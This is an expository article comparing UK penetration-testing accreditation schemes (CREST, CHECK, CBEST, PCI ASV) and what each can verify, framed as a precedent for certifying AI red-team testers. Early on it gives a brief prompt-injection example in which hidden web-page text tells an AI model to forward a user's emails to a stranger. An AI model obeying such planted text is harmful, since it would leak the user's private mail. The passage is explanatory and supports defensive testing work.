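# Penetration-testing accreditation schemes as precedents for certifying AI testers

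## What can an accreditation of security testers verify?

In an accreditation scheme for security testers, an outside body vouches for the companies or people that organisations hire to attack their computer systems. Most established schemes cover penetration testing, an authorised attack on a system to find weaknesses and report them to its owner. UK government departments and the payment card industry rely on such schemes because buyers can rarely judge the quality of a test on their own. Companies now buy comparable attacks on AI models and have the same trouble judging their quality.

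### Tests, scans and red teaming

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the UK government's technical authority on computer security. Its *CHECK penetration testing* compares a penetration test to a medical check-up because the owner learns of problems early enough to treat them. Suppose a town council hires a tester and gives her an ordinary staff account. On a shared drive she finds an old script containing an administrator's password, which she uses to log in as the administrator and open the payroll database. Her report describes each step and how the council can block it.

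A vulnerability scan is an automated check for known weaknesses, in which people do little or no attacking. On the same council network, a scanner would connect to each machine, read the name and version of its software, and look these up in a library of products with known flaws. It might flag a server that lacks last month's security patch or a printer that still has its factory password, but it would probably miss the script. According to the NCSC's *Vulnerability scanning tools and services*, scanning cannot match a penetration test in breadth or depth. Scanning is useful because it finds common problems cheaply, which leaves human testers free to work on the complicated ones.

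AI red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI model, or a product built on one, behave harmfully, insecurely or against its rules. For example, a tester might hide text in a web page instructing any AI that reads it to forward the user's latest emails to a stranger, then ask an AI assistant to summarise the page. If the assistant forwards the emails, the tester has found a weakness in how the model responds to text. Such a weakness can exist even when all the software is up to date and every password is safe.

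The main schemes for penetration testers and scanning companies date from between 1999 and 2007. Under CHECK, NCSC-approved companies test the systems of UK public bodies and critical national infrastructure. Intertek's *PSN Code of Connection IT Health Check (ITHC)* says that Intertek's testing business became one of CHECK's four founding members in 1999. CREST, a not-for-profit membership body that accredits testing companies and examines individual testers, has been active since 2006, and its *Our Vision* reports over 500 accredited members. The payment card scheme dates from September 2006, when five card brands founded the PCI Security Standards Council. According to the Council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006), its tasks include certifying approved scanning vendors (ASVs), the companies that run external vulnerability scans for firms handling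 card payments. The Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) certificate, for individuals who pass a practical hacking exam, debuted in 2007, according to the company history in OffSec's *Build cyber workforce resilience with continuous learning & skill development*.

### Why the quality of a test is hard to see

The detection rate is the share of the weaknesses in a system that a tester or scanner finds. Buyers cannot calculate it from a test report, because the report lists only the weaknesses the tester found and nobody knows the total. Suppose a hospital and a law firm each receive a report of three weaknesses. If the hospital's system had four and the law firm's had twenty, their testers' detection rates were 75% and 15%.

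A short list of findings may mean that the system is secure or that the test was weak, and the system's owner may never learn which. A missed weakness can go unexploited for years. When an attacker gets in, the owner may be unable to tell whether the weakness already existed on the day of the test. Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer cannot assess its quality even after using it.

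The fullest evidence on how buyers cope comes from *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2016), which drew on interviews with 54 people, mostly in the UK, including testers, clients, and staff of the bodies that set requirements for both. Clients often could not tell providers apart, even among some that held CREST or CHECK approval. One client said that buying a test felt "like you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert". Part of the trouble was that providers sold different services as a "penetration test". Some did not exploit weaknesses by default and only judged that an attack would probably work, while others did break in, with the client's consent.

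Opinions of the finished reports also varied. Knowles, Baron and McGarr's *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*, an earlier account of the same interviews, quotes clients whose remarks ranged from "very impressed" to "often basically a Nessus output in PDF format". Nessus is a vulnerability scanner, so the second client was complaining of paying for a test and getting a scan. Providers rated their own reports highly and everyone else's poorly, as competitors might be expected to, so their opinions should not count for much. Among clients, small ones were the most satisfied, and the larger the client, the more variation it saw. Perhaps large organisations buy more tests and so encounter more bad ones. But the interviewees also regarded large enterprises as the only clients who understood what they needed. If that is right, the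 clients best able to judge the reports found their quality the least consistent.

Several clients who needed a CHECK test to join the government's shared network believed that other public bodies were deliberately narrowing the scope of their tests to keep awkward findings out of the report. This is hearsay, though two CHECK providers had heard the same. A short report may therefore also mean that a competent tester looked only where the client expected nothing to turn up.

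All of this evidence is opinion gathered a decade ago. It shows that buyers felt unable to judge the tests they bought, but not that the tests were bad. Knowles and colleagues found no empirical review of how effective penetration testing was in practice.

### Accreditation and certification

CREST presents its approval process as an answer to this "asymmetry of information" between seller and buyer. It uses "accreditation" for the approval of a company and "certification" for the credential an individual earns by passing an exam. Outside the security industry, "accreditation" has an older and stricter meaning, and a buyer who knows that meaning may assume CREST accreditation means more than it does.

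In the strict sense, only national accreditation bodies grant accreditation. Britain's is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which the government recognises as the sole body for assessing testing organisations against international standards. UKAS's *Why leave your testing to chance?* (2022) defines certification as a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. Accreditation, by contrast, is an authoritative body's formal recognition of competence at particular tasks. The standard for testing laboratories is usually ISO/IEC 17025. Assessors examine the staff's technical competence, the validity of the test methods, the state of the equipment, the handling of samples and the laboratory's checks on its own data. Peer bodies abroad also evaluate UKAS, under a separate standard for accreditation bodies.

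ISO/IEC 17025 requires a management system in line with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. UKAS warns buyers against accepting an ISO 9001 certificate in place of ISO/IEC 17025, because ISO 9001 contains no technical requirements for personnel or operations. A laboratory could follow all its documented procedures and still measure badly. The same warning applies to security testers, many of whom hold and advertise ISO 9001 certificates.

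Even a strict accreditation covers only the activities on the laboratory's schedule. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, is accredited for IT security work. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for the firm lists security evaluations under the NCSC's own procedures, such as the one for assessing commercial security products, but does not name penetration testing. A client who wanted an ordinary penetration test from an accredited laboratory would have to ask whether the accreditation covered it. Security-industry schemes have similar limits. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) tells buyers that the NCSC has not assessed any CHECK company's ability to analyse industrial control equipment or other specialist technology.

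CREST and UKAS both call their approval "accreditation", but they assess applicants differently. CREST writes its own requirements for member companies. According to its *Accreditation overview*, CREST staff review the application forms and supporting documents, and have the right to audit the company on site. The company then joins and pays an annual fee. This approval still has some value, and most of the people Knowles and colleagues interviewed thought that CREST and CHECK had done much to raise professional standards in the UK.

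The difference between accrediting a company and certifying an individual matters just as much to a buyer. Accreditation covers the company, whichever testers it assigns to a job, while a certificate belongs to an individual tester, who keeps it when changing employers. At the time of the interviews, a tester with a CREST or CHECK qualification could work for a company outside both schemes, and a company inside them could employ testers without such a qualification.

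### Four things a scheme owner can examine

A scheme owner, the body that sets the requirements and grants or withdraws approval, can check a company's processes, its staff's credentials, the skill they show in a test, and the work they deliver to clients. Schemes usually combine these checks. For example, the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) has rules on the company, its testers' qualifications, testing methods and the report.

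**Processes** are the easiest to inspect because most of the evidence is on paper. A reviewer can check that a company carries insurance, vets its staff, protects what it learns about its clients' weaknesses and has a complaints process. Buyers should care about these things because a penetration tester ends up with a list of ways to break into the client's network. But the paperwork does not show how much the testers find. Both CREST and CHECK required companies to have a defined testing method, but when Knowles and colleagues asked 32 providers about theirs, one answer was "Whatever's available". A written method does not prove that coverage is good, though Knowles and colleagues also caution that the lack of a common method does not prove that it is poor.

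The scheme owner can check testers' **credentials**, meaning certificates or titles that somebody else has often awarded. This costs little and establishes that a named person once met a known standard. Whether that standard matters depends on the credential's predictive validity, which is how well it forecasts later performance on real work. One could measure this by taking the exam scores of, say, a hundred testers, waiting a year, having them all attack the same system, and checking whether those with higher scores found more vulnerabilities. An exam can be hard, fair and respected but still predict performance poorly if it rewards different skills from those the job requires. A skilled tester may also not get to use the skill. Some providers told Knowles and colleagues that engagements had become too short for them to try out new attack code properly before using it on a client.

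Instead of trusting a certificate, the scheme owner can verify an applicant's skill by testing them on a system whose weaknesses it already knows. A detection rate is easy to calculate only in this kind of test, because the examiner knows how many weaknesses were planted. If a laboratory network contains forty and the applicant reports thirty of them, the rate is 75%. The examiner also has to count false alarms, or an applicant could score well by reporting every suspicion. The PCI Council tests scanning vendors this way on its own infrastructure. Exams such as the OSCP test individuals this way, though the buyer then has to rely on a credential, as with any other certificate.

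Such a test covers only what its designers thought to include. Applicants also know they are being examined, and a company can send its best people. Running the test also takes resources. The NCSC's predecessor used to run a practical "assault course" for CHECK testers, but Knowles and colleagues report that it could not keep up with demand, so it stopped examining skill directly and began examining credentials, in the form of qualifications from industry bodies.

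Reports delivered to real clients are the closest a scheme owner can get to checking what the buyer pays for. A reviewer who reads them can tell whether the tester described each weakness accurately, whether the advice is usable, and whether somebody has passed off a scanner's output as a penetration test. What the review shows depends heavily on how the reports are chosen. At the time of the interviews, CHECK companies sent in two examples a year of the work that best showed their technical ability, in addition to the government's own review of reports. Because the companies chose these examples, they showed what a company could do at its best rather than its usual standard, which the NCSC now checks by random sampling. CREST did not audit reports at that time, and Knowles and colleagues saw a practical obstacle to doing so, since private clients may not want a third party reading about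 the holes in their systems.

But a reviewer, like the client, cannot tell from the report which weaknesses the tester missed. A clear, well-argued report on three weaknesses reads the same whether the system had four or twenty. To check for missed weaknesses, someone would have to test the same system again before it changed, or plant a few weaknesses in it beforehand without telling the tester.

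## What does CREST check before it accredits a testing company?

CREST decides whether to accredit a penetration-testing company mainly by reading its policies, template contracts, account of how it tests and staff details. CREST's public description of the process doesn't mention an assessor watching the company test a client's system.

### The application

An applicant signs a mutual non-disclosure agreement, then fills in a form about the whole company once and a separate form for each service it wants accredited, such as penetration testing or incident response. CREST's *The Accreditation Pathway* lists the application fee as £1,200. According to CREST's *Membership FAQs*, the accreditation team reviews an application within six weeks, and a company that falls short may resubmit once at no extra cost. If CREST still refuses, the company can appeal to a committee that CREST assembles for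 the case, with members the company has agreed to.

CREST does not show applications to its council members or exam assessors, some of whom work for the applicant's competitors. It tells applicants that the process is "not a one-time pass or fail test" and that the aim is to help companies mature. A successful application therefore shows that the company eventually had the right paperwork, perhaps after CREST pointed out what was missing.

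### Company-wide requirements

The same guidance is the most detailed public account of what CREST expects of the company as a whole, though parts of it may predate the current standard. Companies must vet their staff to at least BS 7858, a British standard for security screening. Contractors may work on CREST tests if they agree in writing to follow the company's procedures. A company fails automatically if it has less than £500,000 of professional indemnity insurance. Cover between £500,000 and £2.5 million counts as a "minor exception", and CREST allows only three of these per application.

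Other requirements are looser. CREST encourages companies to hold certificates for quality management and information security, but accepts other evidence of suitable controls. It recommends but does not require induction programmes and exit interviews, and it lets companies decide on their own physical security.

CREST asks for contract templates, not the statements of work that the company has signed with clients. A template is enough to show whether the standard terms cover insurance, the law and sign-off. If a client later complains, CREST compares what the company did with the procedures it submitted. The company must also submit its own complaints procedure and, according to CREST's *Complaints Process Company* (2026), bring it into line with CREST's after approval. Much of the application therefore consists of promises. CREST checks at the outset that they are adequate, but may only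 find out whether the company keeps them if something goes wrong.

### The penetration-testing standard

CREST published its penetration-testing standard in 2025. It emails the standard to anyone who fills in a short form, according to its *Our Accreditation Standards*. King's *Introducing the new CREST Penetration Testing Accreditation Standard* summarises the standard's six domains: preparation, scoping, execution, reporting, people, and tools. King writes for Sentrium, a testing company whose director helped CREST develop the standard, so the article's praise is weak evidence of the standard's quality, but its summary is specific.

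Before a test, the company must have contracts in place, brief the client, document what the client wants and agree on how they will communicate. During the test, it must follow a defined method, protect the client's data and have clear procedures for exploitation (using a weakness to break in). It must check the quality of its reports and use a defined system to rate the severity of findings. Staff need technical expertise and must keep learning. CREST also looks for involvement in the wider security community, such as publishing research or developing open-source tools. The company's own tools must be effective, secure and up to date. It must combine automated and manual techniques, so a company that only ran a scanner would not meet the written requirement. In 2026, CREST added optional requirements for AI-enabled testing (Infosecurity Magazine, *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled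 Pentesting Accreditation*).

CREST's reviewers check that a company's testing method keeps tests legal, within scope and under control. Each company writes its own method because CREST does not prescribe one. CREST (2023) says in its guidance on "defensible" penetration tests that testers might have to assess anything from a mobile phone to an aircraft carrier, and that a prescriptive approach covering both would be incredibly complex. Two accredited companies could therefore attack the same network in different ways and find different weaknesses.

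Applicants can submit evidence from real jobs with the client's details removed. But CREST encourages companies to choose whatever best demonstrates their approach, so any client reports in the application are likely to be good ones.

CREST requires extra checks for some related services. According to its *Discipline requirements*, a company seeking accreditation for vulnerability assessment, which is closer to scanning, takes a technical assessment of its capability and use of tools. If a company runs a security operations centre, where staff watch clients' networks for attacks, CREST audits it remotely to confirm that it uses the procedures it submitted. CREST lists neither step for penetration testing. It is odd to test skill directly for the more automated service but not for the one that depends more on the individual tester, though perhaps the output of a scan is easier to mark.

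The 2023 guidance nonetheless states that accredited companies have shown their process to be "capable of identifying and exploiting security vulnerabilities". Without a practical test, that assurance is based largely on the companies' own documents.

### Who does the testing

CREST judges a company's testers on their skills and experience "or any qualifications they may hold", and tries to make sure that the team has enough competent people. The company must enter everyone who delivers the accredited service in a register of skilled persons, but they need not have passed CREST's exams or hold a certificate from anyone else unless a particular scheme requires it.

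CREST leaves much of the judgement about consultants' qualifications to the member company. Its code of conduct for member companies (CREST, 2023) defines a consultant as a skilled person whom the company "deems" appropriately qualified for the job. In the code, CREST also tells members to use consultants with "the appropriate certification(s)", without naming any.

This flexibility is defensible, because a tester with ten years' experience and no certificate may well be better than one who passed an exam last month. But the buyer has to ask which kind of tester will do the work. The 2023 code helps by requiring members to disclose the qualifications of everyone who scopes, carries out or signs off a CREST job.

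UK financial regulators are stricter. Since 2014, they have used a scheme called CBEST to assess how well banks and other important financial firms withstand cyber attacks, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. One company studies who might attack the firm and how. Another then imitates those attackers, normally on the live systems the firm uses to serve its customers.

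The Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide* requires both the testing company and the company that gathers the intelligence to belong to CREST, hold a separate CBEST accreditation, and employ people with particular CREST certificates. The testing company needs a Certified Simulated Attack Manager, whose exam covers project management and the risks to working systems as well as penetration testing, and a Certified Simulated Attack Specialist, who is highly experienced in attack techniques. The intelligence company needs a Certified Threat Intelligence Manager. Certified individuals sign off all major activities and deliverables, and anyone can check their credentials by emailing CREST. A bank that suspects its provider of using underqualified staff must tell the regulator.

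The Bank's reasons concern safety as much as finding weaknesses. A clumsy attack on a live payment system could stop people from being paid, and the guide describes using accredited providers as a way to reduce the risk of such damage. A careful tester would meet that aim even if they found few weaknesses.

CBEST also gives companies a commercial reason to join CREST, because a bank cannot hire a provider outside the register for these assessments, however good its testers are. Each assessment is a substantial piece of work, taking about nine to twelve months, including roughly fourteen weeks of penetration testing. Some of the demand for CREST membership therefore comes from regulators' rules and would exist even if accredited companies tested no better than others.

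### Renewal and the Pathway stages

Membership lasts twelve months, and companies renew it by paying the annual fee and confirming that they still meet the requirements. CREST also carries out "periodic reassessment", but its FAQs give no interval. According to CREST's *Company Complaints Handing Process*, members resubmit their policies every year, and CREST reserves the right to reassess them fully every three years but doesn't commit to doing so. Buyers can ask a company when CREST last examined it in full.

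In July 2025 CREST (2025) announced two stages for companies that are not ready for accreditation. At the Pathway stage, a company registers, meets some basic requirements, signs the code of conduct and pays £250 a year. At Pathway+, it pays £1,500 a year and also rates itself against CREST's company-wide standard and the standard for at least one service, then formally attests that its answers are accurate. CREST does not review the answers. A company may spend two years at each stage before it has to move up.

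The Pathway gives young companies a list of what they lack and brings them under a code of conduct earlier than before. It gives buyers almost no new evidence about the quality of testing, and it may confuse them, because companies at both stages receive a CREST logo and a listing on its website years before anyone independent has reviewed their methods. CREST forbids these companies to present themselves as accredited members and leaves them out of the website's supplier search, so the search is a safer guide than a logo on a sales brochure.

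### Complaints and sanctions

A member company signs the company code of conduct when it joins and again every year. Its testers have a separate code, CREST's *Code of Conduct Individual All* (2025), which requires them to comply with the company's procedures. CREST replaced the 2023 company code with *Code of Conduct Company All Consultants* (2024), which keeps much the same headings.

CREST's 2023 code requires a company to document the scope of each job, including any exclusions, and to declare any interest in products it recommends. If a client wants something unrealistic or illegal, the company must object in writing. These duties apply only when the contract names CREST. For example, an accredited company could offer a law firm two quotes, with the cheaper one stating that the work will not follow CREST's rules. The same testers might do the job either way, but the code would cover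 only the more expensive version. Even when the code applies, CREST "does not underwrite the result". The code also forbids members from disparaging CREST, so public praise from member companies is weak evidence of the scheme's value.

A client with a complaint should first try to settle it with the company. If that fails, the client writes to CREST, whose head of governance investigates under the chief executive's oversight. CREST can demand documents and interview the company's staff. It sends the company an initial view, considers the reply and, where appropriate, agrees a list of corrective actions with deadlines. It may also ask outside experts to review its recommendations, if both sides accept the experts. CREST expects to deal with most complaints within eight weeks. If the company has breached the code, CREST can suspend or expel it, bar it from rejoining, bar its consultants from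 CREST exams, or reclaim the cost of the investigation.

This route works best for failures that clients can see. A hospital will notice if a tester crashes its booking system or emails the report to the wrong person, but it will rarely complain about a weakness the tester missed.

The best-known public case involved NCC Group, a large British testing company, and began after CREST exam material leaked in 2020. CREST investigated allegations that a few of the company's employees had broken its code of conduct and a non-disclosure agreement between about 2012 and 2014. NCC Group (2021) reported that the investigation found no evidence that the company knew of the breaches or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage in an exam. The company accepted CREST's requirements. Because the dispute was about exam secrecy, we can learn little from it about how CREST would treat a company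 that tested badly.

There seems to be no public case of CREST expelling a member for poor testing. This could mean members test well, clients seldom detect poor work, or CREST settles matters quietly. CREST's rules keep investigations confidential, and CREST promises only to consider telling "appropriate third parties" when it removes a company.

### What the 2015 interviews found, and what CREST changed

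In 2015, Knowles and colleagues published interviews with 32 people at testing providers, 15 at clients and 7 elsewhere, as part of a joint project of Lancaster University and the national standards body BSI. The praise for CREST's effect on professional standards came partly from insiders, since 18 of the 32 people at providers worked for CREST members. But interviewees also said that companies had often adopted formal systems for managing quality and information security to gain approval.

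A few interviewees complained that the governance of bodies such as CREST was not independent enough of the industry. CREST's present structure partly supports this. Member companies can vote and stand in elections for its regional councils, and those who win may go on to sit on the International Council, which hears appeals against expulsion. A company's competitors could therefore help decide its appeal. They might be lenient because they could face expulsion themselves one day, or harsh because they would gain from losing a competitor. CREST has some safeguards. Its own employees make the original decision and take no part in the appeal, and its *Conflict of Interest/Impartiality Policy* (2026) provides for a register of council members' interests.

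Many interviewees wanted an independent professional body like those in medicine or law, where a regulator can stop someone from practising. Support came mostly from managers. Working testers feared that somebody might one day use such a body to restrict security research.

Dissatisfaction with the tests themselves was mainly about scoping and reporting. Providers scoped jobs in similar ways, mostly with questionnaires, but some clients wanted fewer forms and more meetings. Reports followed a common outline, but providers rated the severity of weaknesses differently. Some used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public formula, while others used "high, medium and low" or a formula of their own, so a client that changed provider could not easily tell whether its security had improved.

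Clients also wanted reports to explain the underlying causes of weaknesses, but only seven of the 32 people at providers said theirs did. Nine said they included a proof of concept, such as a command the client could run to check whether a repair had worked. Most providers offered a retest instead, usually for an extra fee, and one called leaving out such material a "business decision". Knowles and colleagues blamed the poor reports on operational choices rather than a lack of individual skill. If they were right, harder exams would not have improved the reports.

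CREST's defensible penetration test guidance, issued in June 2023, addresses several of these complaints. For each weakness, a report that follows the guidance must give a CVSS rating, advice on fixing it, and enough information for the client to reproduce it. The report must also include a timeline of the test and any restrictions on its scope. The list of minimum contents does not include an analysis of underlying causes.

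The guidance also sets stricter requirements for individuals than company accreditation does. Everyone who scopes, delivers or signs off the test must have a CREST identification number and have signed the code of conduct within the past year, and the report must list their qualifications. CREST accepts certificates from other bodies, such as the OSCP, which qualifies someone to scope and carry out the test but not to sign it off, although another part of the guidance allows any company officer to sign it off.

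Buyers get these protections only if they ask for a test of this kind, and they still have to agree the scope with the provider. In CREST's example, a test of a single web application could cover the application and everything it runs on, or only the part that decides what each user may do. Either would qualify if the tester first explained where weaknesses were likely. CREST concedes that this freedom leaves room for mismatched expectations and for "market failure to continue". It has created a separate programme for web and mobile applications with more defined scoping, based on public security standards from the non-profit OWASP.

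Two interviewees at providers wanted CREST to start auditing client reports. The 2023 guidance recommends that companies give every defensible test a reference number that they could share with CREST during a complaint or, if the client's contract allows, at the annual review. CREST could use those numbers to pick reports at random, but the guidance does not commit CREST to reading any.

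## What does the UK government check under CHECK?

Unlike CREST members, CHECK companies must send the NCSC the reports they write for clients, except those on highly classified systems. The NCSC reviews a sample of these reports. The rules are in the *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard*. Version 1.1, from November 2024, seems to be the latest one public, although the NCSC plans to review the standard every autumn.

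### Who has to use it

Only some of the organisations for which the NCSC developed CHECK have to use it. The government's guidance *IT Health Check (ITHC)*, updated in 2022, tells central government to hire a CHECK company, but other public bodies may choose testers from CREST or from two smaller British schemes, the Tiger Scheme and the Cyber Scheme. Cradduck (2025), in *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025*, says instead that CHECK is compulsory for any system that handles OFFICIAL information, the lowest government classification. That would cover nearly the whole public sector. The government's guidance is the safer source, because Cradduck writes for Pen Test Partners, which sells CHECK tests.

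Even central government departments have had some choice about using CHECK. According to *Communication–Electronics Security Group CHECK*, part of an older handbook for testers, the NCSC's predecessor had no power to make departments hire CHECK companies, so "they use who they like". According to *How to arrange and manage penetration tests*, from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), staff there arrange external tests through CHECK, but the ministry's own security team can test a service instead.

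The Cyber Scheme's *Becoming a CHECK Provider* explains that companies can apply only when the NCSC opens applications, which it does periodically as the need arises, and that each invited company has four weeks to apply. The company submits two recent test reports by the person it proposes as Team Leader. Membership is free, whereas the older handbook includes a complaint that paying the fee was the hardest part of getting in.

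CHECK covers penetration tests. In November 2026 the NCSC launched a separate scheme, Cyber Adversary Simulation, to test how well critical organisations can defend themselves (Muncaster, 2026, *NCSC Launches Cyber Adversary Testing to Help Build Resilience*).

### The company and its testers

A CHECK company must hold Cyber Essentials Plus, a government-backed certificate for basic security controls, covering every system that holds clients' information. When a company joins, the NCSC also checks its credit rating and whether the company or its officers have convictions for offences such as fraud. The NCSC warns buyers that these checks describe the company on the day they are done, and that membership does not guarantee that using the company carries no security risk.

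The company must name a Service Owner, who is responsible for the whole service, and a Technical Lead, who is responsible for the quality of the testing and the reports. The NCSC normally expects the Technical Lead to be an experienced penetration tester but does not require it.

The rules on testers are stricter than CREST's. Only registered Team Leaders and Team Members may work on a CHECK test. A Team Leader needs a professional title at Principal level or higher, a record of satisfactory work with clients and a permanent job at the company. A Team Member needs a Practitioner title and may be a subcontractor. Both need Security Check (SC) clearance, the government's vetting for people who handle sensitive material, and neither may do CHECK work for more than one company.

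Each test has a Primary Team Leader, who is responsible for the team's conduct and the final report. The leader must be qualified in the relevant discipline, either web applications or infrastructure (networks and the machines on them). The NCSC's older, undated *Service Provision Guidelines* required a Team Leader to be on site throughout the test, but the Primary Team Leader now only has to be contactable. A client who wants the most senior tester to do the testing personally should ask for that when agreeing the work.

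### The duty to test for the obvious

Before the test, a Team Leader meets the client's technical staff and the managers responsible for the risks, and advises on what testing would give a full picture of the system's weaknesses. If the client wants a test that the company thinks is unsuitable, the company must record its advice and the client's decision in the report. If the client puts a fragile system off limits, the company must assess it in some other way, for example by checking whether its software is up to date. Some people told Knowles and colleagues that their peers narrowed the scope of tests to avoid bad news. A public body can still do this, but the report should now contain some evidence of it.

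Within the agreed scope, the company must test for "all obvious potential vulnerabilities". The NCSC lists minimum activities for two kinds of test but does not define "obvious". On a network, testers must map the devices, identify the services each one offers, look for weaknesses and exploit them. They must then continue as a real attacker would, such as by gaining higher privileges or moving to other machines. On a web application, they must cover OWASP's list of the ten most serious risks and log in as users with different privileges. They must also try specific attacks such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a page that other people will open. The NCSC says it based its definitions of these activities on text from a Perplexity language model.

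Checking that a tester carried out an activity is easier than checking that they did it well. Suppose a council's benefits website shows each resident's file at a web address ending in a number, and changing the number brings up another resident's file. A tester who logs in as a resident and then as a clerk, but never edits the address, can claim to have tested with different users. Many testers would call the missed flaw obvious, but the NCSC could hardly hold the tester responsible for missing it unless somebody else found it.

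The older guidelines used the same phrase, but they also required testers to cover NCSC-recommended sources of vulnerabilities and to treat the most recently publicised flaws as a particularly significant risk. The current Standard has neither requirement.

Testers may also examine a sample of the machines. The NCSC says only that the sample must suit the system, while the government's IT health check guidance sets a minimum of 10% for large estates. If a department has 2,000 laptops and the testers pick 200 at random, a flaw on a single laptop has a 10% chance of being in the sample. If 20 laptops have the flaw, the chance of picking at least one of them is about 88%. Sampling is therefore much more likely to catch a mistake in the standard setup than one on a single machine that somebody configured differently.

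### How the NCSC reviews reports

Every CHECK contract must give the testing company the right to pass its report to the NCSC. The company uploads reports on systems below SECRET to a secure portal. For systems at SECRET or above, the client keeps the report and produces it on request.

Clients who buy a CHECK test must agree to share the report with the NCSC, even if they would prefer to keep it confidential. This is easier to accept because the NCSC is the government's own security authority, but some clients are still uncomfortable. The NCSC tells them that only authorised people can open the reports and that it will never "name and shame" an organisation. It uses the reports to check testing companies' work and to find weaknesses common across the public sector, so that it can issue advice or commission work to fix them.

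The NCSC already holds member companies' reports and samples them at random throughout the year, so members can no longer pick their best work for review. Companies applying to join still choose which reports to submit.

The protection random sampling gives depends on how many reports the NCSC reads, which it doesn't seem to publish. If it read one report in fifty, a company that wrote five poor reports in a year would have roughly a 10% chance of the NCSC reading at least one of them. *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme* (Cradduck, 2025) says that the NCSC now reviews more reports and does so more often.

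There is no public marking scheme, but the NCSC's reporting rules suggest what reviewers look for. A report needs a summary for non-technical readers and an account of the scope, including any sampling and any restrictions the client imposed. Where possible, the testers must confirm that each weakness is real. They must also list the machines it affects and recommend a fix, with an alternative if the full fix will take too long. They must not favour any vendor's products, and they must use neutral language, such as "allow list" instead of "white list".

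Some of these rules address complaints that Knowles and colleagues heard. Every report must rate risks as high, medium, low or informational, and may add a CVSS score. This gives clients one scale, although two companies could still rate the same weakness differently, because the rating depends partly on how much harm each thinks it would do to the client. One client had complained that CHECK reports rarely analysed the underlying causes of weaknesses. Testers must now group similar weaknesses, which may make a common cause easier to see, but they do not have to identify it.

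The review seems to catch bad work. Cradduck says the NCSC found that too many reports were still "tool output dumps", in which testers passed on a scanner's results without interpreting them. This is one company's second-hand account, with no figures. But if it is right, approved companies with qualified Team Leaders were still sending government clients something close to raw scanner output, and the NCSC learned of it by reading the reports.

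When the NCSC criticises a report, the company's Technical Lead must act on the feedback. Cradduck warns that the Primary Team Leader could lose CHECK status over an inadequate report. Under the older guidelines, the NCSC would tell the company what was wrong, might then monitor it more closely, and could start a formal dispute if the problem continued. The current Standard lists no penalties. There seem to be no public figures on how many reports fail or how many testers have lost their status.

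The client may never hear about a failed review. In 2015, Knowles and colleagues wrote that the government raised problems with the customer, the company or both. The NCSC now says that it shares the results of its reviews only with the company. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to accept criticism, but a department choosing between two CHECK companies can see only that both are still in the scheme, not which one writes better reports.

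A report can also satisfy every rule without revealing what the testers missed. The report on the council's benefits website would state that testers tried different kinds of user and found no problem with access, and the reviewer would find nothing in it to contradict that. A careful reviewer can notice some omissions. For example, the report might list a server running outdated software but no matching weakness, or allow only two days for testing 400 machines.

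Watching the test would reveal more, because an observer could see that nobody edited the web address. Under the older guidelines, companies were supposed to give five working days' notice of each CHECK test, and NCSC staff attended some. The current Standard does not mention such visits, though companies must also follow a separate document on working practices.

The NCSC could get some evidence about missed flaws from the reports it already has. Suppose one company tests a department's network this year and another tests it next year. If the second company finds a server that nobody has updated for five years, and the server was in scope both times, the first company probably missed it. A single case proves little, because scopes change and reports leave things out, but several hundred pairs of reports could show whether some companies miss much more than others. The NCSC has an in-house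 data science team working on the reports, but it describes that work only as tracking vulnerabilities and trends, not as comparing companies.

### From an assault course to professional titles

The government used to test Team Leaders itself, on a practical "assault course". The NCSC's older guidelines list its main subjects as UNIX, Windows NT, network protocols, testing tools and firewalls. A company could carry out CHECK tests only if it had "Green Light" status, which required at least one person who had passed the course. Team Members did not have to pass it. The government approved them on their experience and qualifications, and they worked under a Team Leader's supervision.

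The older handbook says that Team Leaders had to retake the course every three years but should not "expect it to change much". So even a direct test of skill can become outdated if nobody updates it. According to Knowles and colleagues, when demand outgrew the course, the government began to accept exams from CREST, the Tiger Scheme and the Cyber Scheme instead. The government still made the final decision on each tester, partly using criteria it did not publish.

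Most recently, in November 2024, the NCSC replaced "approved exams" in the CHECK Standard with the UK Cyber Security Council's titles. The Council, which has a royal charter, sets standards for the profession and keeps a register of people who meet them. HM Government (2024) promised to use those standards to define the skills that companies need to deliver NCSC-recognised services.

Team Leaders had until 31 March 2025 to obtain a Principal or Chartered title. Team Members already on the NCSC's register on 4 December 2024 had until 31 March 2026 to obtain a Practitioner title, while new ones needed it before they could join, according to The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications*. Anyone who missed their deadline could not do CHECK work until they had the title. One answer in CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing* says Team Members need Principal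 level, but the Standard and the rest of CREST's page say Practitioner.

### What a title adds to the exam

Testers still have to pass a technical exam from CREST or the Cyber Scheme. To get the title, they are also assessed on what the Cyber Scheme calls "soft skills". The UK Cyber Security Council's *Standard of Professional Competence and Commitment* (2023) describes these skills for the two higher grades, Principal and Chartered. Principals should be able to define the scope of a large or complex test, understand the relevant law and the risks to the client's business, and keep accurate records. They should also know whether a weakness is serious enough to report immediately or can wait for the final report, and be comfortable presenting findings to senior managers. Chartered testers need more depth and should be able to address a board.

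These are sensible things to assess, given that Knowles and colleagues' interviewees complained more about scoping and reports than about technical skill. But Principal is an odd match for the role of Team Leader, because The Cyber Scheme's *Application Guidance for Professional Registration* says a Principal contributes to engagements "whilst not necessarily leading them". The NCSC's separate requirement for a record of satisfactory work with clients may partly make up for this.

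Applicants describe their past work on a form, and then either other testers interview them or an independent person vouches for them in writing. Two bodies award the titles. CREST (2024) announced a method that needs no interview for most applicants, while the Cyber Scheme appoints assessors, mostly from the industry, to interview applicants.

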